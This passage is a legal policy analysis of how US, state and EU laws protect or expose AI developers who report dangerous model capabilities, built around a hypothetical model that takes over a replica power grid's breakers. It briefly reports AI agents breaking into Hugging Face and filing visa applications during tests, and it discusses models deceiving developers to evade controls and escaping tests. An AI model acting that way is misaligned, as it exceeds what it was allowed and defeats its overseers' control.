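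At the start of December 2026, the act was therefore in force but due to expire on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that a defence bill passed by the House would renew it through 2035. The bill would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, but the definition would not by itself make a model's abilities a cyber threat indicator. The Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version, after a vote to start failed in July.

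If the act expires, indicators that companies shared while it was in force keep their protection, but later reports might not be protected. A developer that discovered the power-grid attack on 10 December could share it under the act that day, but might not have that protection if it waited two days. Congress could renew the act retroactively, as it did in February, but a company could not count on that when deciding whether to report.

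The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that without the act, the government might again lack the private-sector information it needs to understand current threats. It adds that information sharing between companies, and even the market for cybersecurity services, may collapse without the act's explicit permissions.

### The Critical Infrastructure Information Act

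The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, may suit the power-grid finding better. It protects non-public information about the security of essential systems, including potential computer-based attacks and the ability of infrastructure to resist them. The model's ability to take over circuit breakers and the software flaw both seem to fit that definition, though the developer would have to explain what its replica shows about real utilities.

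The act's text in the U.S. Code (2024) bars officials from releasing the information under FOIA. If the company submitted the information in good faith, the act also bars anyone, including federal and state authorities and third parties, from using it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. The families in the blackout therefore could not show the jury the report that the developer had sent to DHS.

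This is a use restriction, and the word "directly" leaves important gaps. The families could still seek the same facts from the developer's engineers and test logs, and the developer could not make the logs secret by copying their contents into a report.

The act does not protect a company from criminal prosecution. Officials may use or disclose the information to further a criminal investigation, and they may give it to Congress or its audit agency. An official who knowingly leaks protected information faces up to a year in prison and must be fired.

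The government can still warn utilities, as long as it takes steps to hide the source and any proprietary details. This makes the act useful for findings that officials need to pass on quickly. Officials could tell utilities which breakers to repair without naming the developer.

To get these protections, the developer must send the report to DHS and mark it with a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection from disclosure. If it reports by phone, it must follow up in writing. The submission must actually be voluntary, so the act excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licence or permit, or during regulatory proceedings. If Congress required developers to obtain a licence before releasing powerful models, test results in the application would probably fall outside the act.

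A submission under this act also does not satisfy a company's other reporting duties. If California required a report on the same event, the developer would have to file it separately, and the federal use restriction would not cover that report.

Congress has since given stronger protection to reports from organisations that suffer cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars courts from admitting a mandatory report as evidence. It also prevents opponents in a lawsuit from demanding the report, or drafts and messages that the company wrote solely to prepare it. They can still seek other records of the attack.

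Under that law, companies in critical sectors will generally have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties were not yet in force in November 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. In any case, the power-grid developer would not qualify, because nobody has attacked its systems. If its model later broke into a real utility, the utility, as the victim, would have to report the incident.

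### Confidential business information under FOIA

FOIA's Exemption 4 can still exempt a report that falls outside these cybersecurity laws. It covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside it. It applies to any agency, so it could protect a biological finding or a report to CAISI.

The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Lower courts had generally required proof that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government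 received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

The power-grid developer should therefore limit who sees the report inside the company and ask CAISI for a written promise of confidentiality before handing it over. Developers often publish summaries of dangerous-capability tests when they release a model, so a journalist could argue that companies don't customarily keep such results private. The developer could answer that it publishes only general results and always withholds the details of a working attack.

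To withhold information under Exemption 4, an agency must also reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. Such harm should be easy to show for instructions for attacking a power grid. It may be harder to show for a bare statement that the company found a problem and delayed a release, which is likely to embarrass the company more than it helps a competitor.

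The exemption is also limited to information that the government obtained from the developer, so a test result that CAISI's own staff produced may not qualify unless releasing it would reveal the developer's confidential information. Officials would need another exemption to withhold a result that doesn't qualify.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, the proposals Congress considered before the 2002 infrastructure act generally either created a separate statutory exemption for such information or adopted an existing court test under Exemption 4. A separate exemption gives a company more certainty, because under Exemption 4 the agency and the courts must judge each document. Exemption 4 also does not cover enforcement or private lawsuits.

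### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

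The power-grid result does not meet the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

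GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that when OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the mandatory reporting threshold. This is unsurprising under the definition, since a computer break-in can be serious without injuring anyone or amounting to a catastrophe.

A separate duty in SB 53 comes closer to collecting capability findings. Large frontier developers must give the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes these summaries as due every three months, but the law also lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

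The power-grid finding might appear in such a summary if the company feared that the model could attack a utility while employees were using it. If the company feared only that criminals might misuse the model after release, the finding would not concern internal use. The summary also might not give utilities enough detail to fix anything.

Incident reports and these risk summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, but the state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, appropriate state agencies and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California's exemption does not bind federal officials, so FOIA determines whether a federal agency that receives a report must release it.

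From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. This could show the public how common certain failures are, though reports from so few developers are hard to anonymise.

SB 53 does not grant immunity for the conduct a company reports or stop the state from using the report as evidence. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the act, such as failing to report or making false statements about catastrophic risk. Merely discovering a dangerous capability is not a violation. Private plaintiffs may still sue over harm under other laws and demand the company's records.

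New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, resembles California's law in many respects and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Matias and Zhang say in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that the law also established DIGIT, an agency that monitors incidents and enforces the rules.

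New York's general open-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and business information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Even so, Matias and Zhang argue that the act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file. That would help a company with few staff but would do little for a developer that mainly fears a lawsuit.

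Any protection under Illinois SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, would have the same geographical limit as the other two laws. Illinois can decide what its agencies publish and which penalties the state imposes, but it cannot stop a federal prosecutor or California's attorney general from acting on the same facts.

### The European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to tell a government what their models can do. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. They can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. Most leading developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

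Under the Code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report explains how the company assessed risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and why it considers those risks acceptable. The power-grid result would belong in this report. But the report is due only by the time of release, so officials might hear nothing for months while the company tested the model, and might never hear anything if the company decided not to release it in Europe.

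Under a separate process, the AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The power-grid test disrupted only a replica, so it would not be a serious incident.

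GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, which California had not required it to report. It adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Officials may therefore learn about a failure in one company's tests while competitors keep running tests with the same weakness.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to respect the confidentiality of what they receive. It specifically protects trade secrets, public security and national security. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings. Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their model reports where necessary to address systemic risks, but may leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

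Even when a report is confidential, the Commission can use what it learns to investigate the developer. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, which may reduce the amount but does not guarantee that a company will avoid a fine.

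Injured people can also seek evidence directly from the company. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can do so by limiting who sees a document instead of excluding it. A European family harmed in a blackout might therefore see test results that the AI Office could not publish.

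### Confidentiality without immunity

Many of these laws keep reports secret, but few grant immunity for the underlying conduct. The laws differ considerably in other respects, as the power-grid case shows.

| Law | Does it cover the power-grid finding? | Does it prevent publication? | Can others use the report against the company? | Does it give immunity for the danger itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
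| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | The software flaw, probably; the model's ability, uncertain | Yes | Regulators face limits; prosecutors can use it for hacking offences; private plaintiffs can seek the company's copy | No, only for sharing and some security monitoring |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | Probably, if the company sends it to DHS with the right marking | Yes | Not directly in civil cases; criminal investigators can | No |
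| FOIA Exemption 4 | Probably | Usually | Yes | No |
| 2022 cyber incident reporting law | No, because nobody attacked the company | Yes, for reports it covers | Courts cannot admit the report, but other records remain available | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it forms part of an internal-use risk assessment | Yes, apart from anonymised totals | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | At least for trade secrets and competitively harmful details | Yes | No |
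| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, around the time of release | Mostly, though the company may publish a summary | Yes | No |

The 2015 act comes closest to being an exception in the table because it gives immunity for warning others and for certain defensive monitoring, though not for releasing a dangerous model. It also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes, so rival AI developers could tell each other about the breaker attack without fear of being prosecuted for collusion.

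Other AI laws contain narrow exceptions. The EU's AI Act lets companies test systems in "regulatory sandboxes" under official supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. Texas's AI law gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through testing, including tests that deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This rewards companies for looking for problems but does not require them to tell the state what they find.

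Existing law therefore gives the power-grid developer little additional reason to report. With a 20% chance of discovery, the company reported only when it had both immunity from the penalty and a use restriction, and none of the laws in the table provides that immunity. Among the laws likely to cover the finding, only the Critical Infrastructure Information Act keeps the report itself out of the families' lawsuit.

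## What has the US government offered AI developers in 2026?

In 2026 the US government repeatedly asked AI developers for information about dangerous models and incidents, but it did not publicly offer them immunity in return. It came closest at a meeting on 12 November, when the SI Force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. Accounts of the meeting differ on whether the limit would protect AI developers or the companies that AI systems attack.

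### The July coordination group

In June President Trump ordered several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), to bring AI developers together with providers of essential services. The White House announced the resulting group in July. Its members tell each other about software flaws they have found, partly to avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal. Developers of open-source models also take part, but Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not say which ones.

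Claims Journal's account mentions no new legal protection for members. They would have to rely on existing law, mainly the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was due to expire on 11 December.

### Bessent's refusal and the Accord

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out broader protection in a CNBC interview on 21 September. Safety researchers had recently warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and one at Anthropic had put the chance at up to 10% within a decade. Bessent accused the AI companies of issuing such warnings while asking the government for a liability shield, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Pringle reported that Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face and said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

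Bessent was refusing to move responsibility for harm from the companies to the government. A use restriction would leave that responsibility with the companies, because they would still have to pay if victims proved their case with other evidence. His remarks therefore don't clearly rule out a narrow protection for reports, though they make any deal that looks like immunity harder for the administration to defend.

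On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) The one-page Accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to four things:

- internal controls to monitor models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems;
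- an independent external auditor to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

As Crowell & Moring describe them, none of these commitments requires a company to tell the government about a dangerous capability. The power-grid result would go to the internal team, the auditor and a few directors, and possibly to no one else. The companies also received no legal protection for signing.

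Signing may even have increased the companies' legal exposure. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A company that publicly promises safety controls and then neglects them could also face an FTC case for deceiving customers.

### October's demand for reports

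Besides Clayton, the SI Force's leaders include Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. The FTC could bring cases against the companies whose reports the task force wants. It began preparing for legal action over the safety of AI products within days of the Accord, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report that draws on Bloomberg.

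The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter made Michael responsible for designing the procedures by which AI companies report cyber incidents to the government, according to *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist. The task force also has 120 days to report to the president on AI's risks and opportunities. Accounts differ on whether that period began when the task force was announced on 4 October or when it adopted the charter, but the deadline falls in the first half of February 2027 either way.

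At this stage the task force was using threats to get companies to report. In October it told developers that they had to notify the government of security incidents, and that those who failed to report and fix them could face unspecified consequences. On 17 October Clayton said of AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

Clayton was responding in part to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to make sure it didn't happen again. MeriTalk reported that he also cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

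If the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, its warning probably did not rest on a specific federal duty to report. Officials could still use general laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, and apply political pressure. But a developer's lawyer would have had trouble naming a federal rule the company would break by staying silent about the power-grid result, especially since the warning concerned incidents.

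Michael's procedures could also affect which legal protections apply. The main federal ones generally depend on reporting to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so developers could lose some protection if the procedures have them report to the Defense Department instead.

The task force has no representative from DHS's own cybersecurity agency, which normally works with utilities and other infrastructure operators. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the group could struggle to work with those operators as a result.

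### Who would the November relief help?

The task force met privately at the White House on 12 November. An unnamed administration official told Bloomberg that members had urged agencies to ease their policies on liability for cyber incidents so that AI companies would report serious ones. The official said agencies should limit liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. Shorouk News, summarizing the Bloomberg report, calls this a shift from the administration's earlier threats to punish companies for unsafe products.

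In a report that CNA carried and that cites a statement from an administration spokesperson, Reuters described two separate discussions. Michael reported progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also considered how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. In this account, the legal relief was for infrastructure providers. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) likewise described the meeting as an effort to get critical sectors to report attacks.

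The task force's statement, which Geller quoted, also suggests that it was thinking of companies that had been attacked. It referred to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". Geller reported that the task force was encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

This is stronger evidence than one unnamed official's account of the purpose, so the relief is probably for victims of AI-driven attacks. An AI developer could still qualify as a victim, for example if criminals used AI to steal its models. Bloomberg's account may also reflect a hope that AI companies would share more if regulators were less severe.

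| Situation | Relief for companies that AI attacks | Relief for AI developers that report incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to break into a utility | Covers the utility | Does not cover the utility |
| Criminals use AI to break into an AI developer | Covers the developer | Covers the developer |
| A developer's model escapes a test and breaks into another company | Covers the other company; the developer's position is unclear | Covers the developer |
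| A model breaks into its developer's replica of a power grid | Covers nobody | Probably covers nobody, because there was no incident |

The third situation, which resembles the Hugging Face attack, is the difficult one. OpenAI could argue that it was also a victim of AI because its agents had overwhelmed the defences around its own test. Most people would probably find this argument unconvincing, since OpenAI built the agents and ran the test. The argument would also conflict with Clayton's position in October that companies are responsible for what their products do.

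Neither reading gives the power-grid developer much reason to share its finding, because limits on federal penalties for cyber incidents would not protect it from the families' lawsuit.

It is also unclear whether a company must report an attack to receive the relief. Suppose regulators would fine a hacked utility 40 for weak security, and have a 20% chance of discovering the attack if the utility doesn't report it. The utility would then pay 40 if it reports the attack, but only 8 on average if it stays silent. If agencies waive the fine only for companies that report, the utility would pay nothing if it reports and still 8 on average if it stays silent, so it has a reason to report.

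But if agencies waive the fine for every company that suffers an AI-driven attack, whether or not it reports the attack, a utility that worries about its reputation will keep quiet. The accounts of the meeting give the purpose of the relief but mention no reporting requirement. They also don't specify which violations agencies should overlook, how anyone would establish that AI had caused an attack, or whether the 12 months refer to the date of the attack or of the enforcement decision.

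### What a recommendation to agencies can do

The SI Force is a group of advisers, so it can recommend a policy but cannot change the law. An agency that followed the recommendation would be using enforcement discretion.

Agencies have wide freedom to decline to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review such decisions. People would therefore find it hard to force an agency to punish a hacked company.

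The company has little legal protection either. Federal law generally gives agencies five years to seek civil penalties, so an official who took office after the 12 months ended could still bring a case over an attack that happened during that period. The company could argue that it relied on the earlier policy, but courts are reluctant to hold the federal government to an informal assurance. A written settlement releasing specific claims would be safer, but an agency would normally agree to one only after it knew what had happened.

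Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. Crowell & Moring noted in October that both groups were investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively.

The administration has separately tried to limit state laws on AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

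The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law in this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these federal moves is a statute. Challenges by xAI and the Justice Department to Colorado's 2024 AI law were a possible test case, but the state replaced that law in May, before any court had ruled on them.

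EPIC is right that a presidential order cannot cancel a state law on its own. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a binding regulation, but only if Congress has authorized it to, and a policy statement is not binding. The November recommendation is an even weaker basis for overriding state law, because it calls for agencies to hold back and creates no conflicting federal rule.

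No agency appears to have publicly adopted the recommendation by early December. The FTC is the agency most worth watching, because Ferguson attended the November meeting and his agency already brings cases against companies with poor data security. But it has also been preparing for possible action against AI companies, so a developer would be unwise to assume that it will treat an incident report leniently.

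### The argument over cyber liability

The administration argues for relief on the grounds that agencies judge companies by outdated standards. A company that takes three weeks to install a security fix might once have been reasonably prompt, but an attacker with a capable model may now need only a day to exploit the flaw. If regulators punish that company for being slow, other companies will tell them less about the attacks they suffer, and officials will lose information they need to warn the next target.

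This argument has some force, but legal standards of reasonable care already depend on the circumstances. A company whose defences were reasonable when the attack happened should be able to justify them to a regulator, even if the attack succeeded. The relief therefore matters most to companies that fell short of the standard and to those that cannot predict how a regulator will judge them. The second group may deserve reassurance, since even an investigation that ends without a penalty is expensive. A clearer standard would help them without protecting careless companies.

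EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, argued against limiting liability in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* on 13 November, the day after the task force met. He warned that AI had sharply increased the pace and scale of vulnerability discoveries over the previous six months, and that limiting liability could make the problem much worse. The administration sees the same trend as a reason to limit liability.

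Butler was criticizing a Senate bill, not the task force's recommendation. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the bill, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, on 24 September. They were responding to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that breached at least nine American telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T.

The bill would create a working group of officials, companies and independent experts inside NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The group would have 18 months to write voluntary security practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident, according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Companies could then ask independent assessors to certify that they follow the practices.

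Cruz argues that voluntary practices can keep up with new threats, while rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated. Almost a year earlier, federal officials had scrapped rules that would have required telecommunications companies to improve their security and certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that Warner was among the Democrats who objected at the time, warning that voluntary codes without penalties would let the Chinese hacking continue.

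Butler says the bill would limit major technology firms' liability and states' authority to take enforcement action against them. Starks and The Record describe the voluntary practices and the certification but do not mention these limits. If certification brings legal protection, the bill would create a safe harbor for companies that adopt good security practices, even if they don't tell the government about any particular danger.

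The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), has only a limited connection to AI developers. It covers telecommunications carriers and other companies in the sector or its supply chain for which the working group writes practices. An AI developer that also sells cloud services to phone companies might qualify, but one that only trains and sells models probably would not.

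Butler's objection still applies to the task force's recommendation, because both proposals would make weak security less expensive. A utility will have less reason to pay to replace old breaker software if regulators have promised not to punish it after an AI-driven attack. How much this matters depends on what else the utility stands to lose. After a blackout, it would lose customers and face repair bills as well as fines, whereas a company that loses other people's personal data may bear little of the harm itself. The case for relief is therefore stronger for the utility than for the data company, but the accounts of the November meeting do not mention this distinction.

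### December: deadlines and a disclosure about encryption

On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six companies that had signed the Accord. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they would put internal controls in place. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these terms from a White House statement and mentions no liability relief.

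External auditors could make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous capability, because more people would know about it. The developer would then have more reason to report the capability, if the auditor could tell the government or the public what it found. An auditor allowed to speak only to the developer's board would add much less pressure.

The day before the meeting, three federal cyber and security agencies, including the NSA, said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. Their statement did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

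This is the year's closest public parallel to the power-grid finding. The companies told the government about something dangerous that their models had helped reveal, apparently before anyone was harmed, and the agencies announced no immunity in return. The case shows that developers will sometimes disclose without immunity. However, a company that finds a weakness in widely used encryption can present the discovery as a scientific achievement, and many other people share responsibility for fixing it. The power-grid developer would probably find disclosure harder, because its report would describe a working attack by a product it hopes to sell.

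## What terms have developers and legislators proposed?

Developers and legislators have proposed more explicit deals than the government has offered. Most would reward a company for joining a federal testing programme, publishing safety documents or passing an audit. None of the main proposals would protect a company specifically for telling officials about a dangerous capability, and a company could often meet the conditions without telling anyone about the power-grid result.

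### OpenAI's plan for a federal partnership

OpenAI proposed the most direct trade in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI policy plan. Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, suggested that AI companies give the federal government "learnings and access" in exchange for relief from state AI rules. By his count, state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

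The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), and joining would be voluntary. The government could set up testing at secure federal sites, share classified intelligence about threats and make it easier for members to win contracts. Lehane also wanted "strong protections" for the information companies shared, but he did not say whether he meant an exemption from FOIA, a use restriction or both.

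He was almost as vague about lawsuits. Participating companies would receive "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. If the protections covered only rules of that kind, the families in the blackout could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but they might have no case if the protections also covered tort law.

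The power-grid developer could join this partnership without reporting its finding. Lehane wanted officials to stay informed about risks and cutting-edge capabilities, but he didn't describe a duty to report particular results or a penalty for withholding them, so a company could let officials test one model and say nothing about another.

Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override the state laws. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. CAISI's voluntary testing resembles part of the plan, but Bessent's refusal in September to provide a liability shield makes the rest harder to revive.

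### Immunity for publishing safety documents

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower deal in June 2025. Her bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), covers errors that AI products make when licensed professionals use them to serve clients. For example, if a doctor relied on an AI product that missed a dangerous drug interaction, the patient could still sue the doctor, but could not sue the developer if it had met the bill's conditions.

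The developer would have to publish a model card describing the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those users normally cannot see. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

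The bill comes close to rewarding disclosure of a specific danger. A developer that discovers "a new and material failure mode" has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for any harm the omission causes. But the developer must tell the public, and the bill provides no confidential channel to the government. A dangerous capability, such as taking over circuit breakers, also may not count as a "failure mode", because the model has succeeded at the task.

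The immunity would not affect the blackout lawsuit, because the attacker is not a professional serving a client. It also excludes recklessness and wilful misconduct, and leaves state fraud claims in place.

Sen. Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state standards discourage investment. This makes some sense because a doctor who knows a product's weaknesses can check its work, though people who depend on a power grid cannot. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

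Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect developers from much larger claims, those over "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. OpenAI backed the bill, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

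A developer would escape liability for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

A developer that was merely careless would therefore owe the victims nothing. The threshold also has the odd effect that victims can lose the right to sue because more people were hurt. If a model acting on its own causes a blackout that does limited property damage, all the victims can sue if 90 people are seriously injured, but none can if 110 are. Supporters of liability limits often argue that no company can insure against a catastrophe, but this bill provides no fund for the victims whose claims it blocks.

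In the power-grid case, if a criminal guided the model step by step, the harm would probably fall outside the definition and the families could sue. If the criminal only named a target and the model did the rest, the developer could claim the shield. The families would reply that the developer was reckless to release the model with weak safeguards after seeing it take over the replica. The test result would be their best evidence, so a developer would have a reason not to run the test.

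The bill also waives both publication conditions if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. A company that has not looked for new abilities may find it easier to claim that it foresaw none.

The transparency report must summarise the results of assessments the company carried out under its protocol. It should therefore include any grid test the protocol required, although the company may redact details to protect model security, trade secrets or proprietary information. If the testers built the replica on their own initiative, the report need not mention it. The company need not disclose anything until it releases the model, so the utilities would get no early warning.

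A company can also qualify without meeting the publication conditions if it has produced a similar protocol and has either agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. Read literally, the bill does not require such a company to publish its protocol. The testing agreement must let the agency study the company's models and release information about its evaluations of public models, but the bill does not require the agency to release anything or the company to hand over its own test results.

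The bill has stalled. On 22 May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee after it missed several deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page *SB3444* (2026).

### Private certification and California's SB 813

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed in 2025 that private organisations certify frontier developers under government supervision. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

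Specialist certifiers could probably update their standards faster than a legislature could update a law, and companies would know in advance what they had to do. But the families in the blackout would sue over misuse, because an attacker used the model. The certifier might learn about the attack on the breakers during its review, but officials would hear of it only if the certification rules required someone to report it to them.

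Under an early version of California's SB 813, approved bodies could certify AI systems, and a legal presumption might then protect developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The version of the bill current in January 2026 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill.

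Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its text, on GovBuddy's page *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the commission nor the presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

So the power-grid developer could tell a jury that it had passed an audit, and the families could reply that the auditor never considered attacks on the grid. The audit might also help the families, because the law does not bar them from using an auditor's report that mentions the breakers.

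The law does not require developers to hire an auditor. The state has until 2028 to decide how to select the auditors it will designate as independent verification organisations. Each designated auditor must then report annually to the state on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings about any particular model. The state would therefore be unlikely to learn of the power-grid result this way.

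The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls it the first law of its kind in the country and says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. The final version preserves victims' claims but gives companies much less reason to volunteer for an audit than the early version did.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Unlike OpenAI's 2025 plan, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argued that following federal rules should not give developers immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. Under the framework, developers would report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, and the reports would be exempt from public-records laws.

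The framework would also require developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and a document called a system card when they released a significantly more capable model. An independent evaluator would read unredacted versions of both and publish its own review.

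Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, dated 29 September 2026, and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico revealed it on 16 October. According to CNA, the bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

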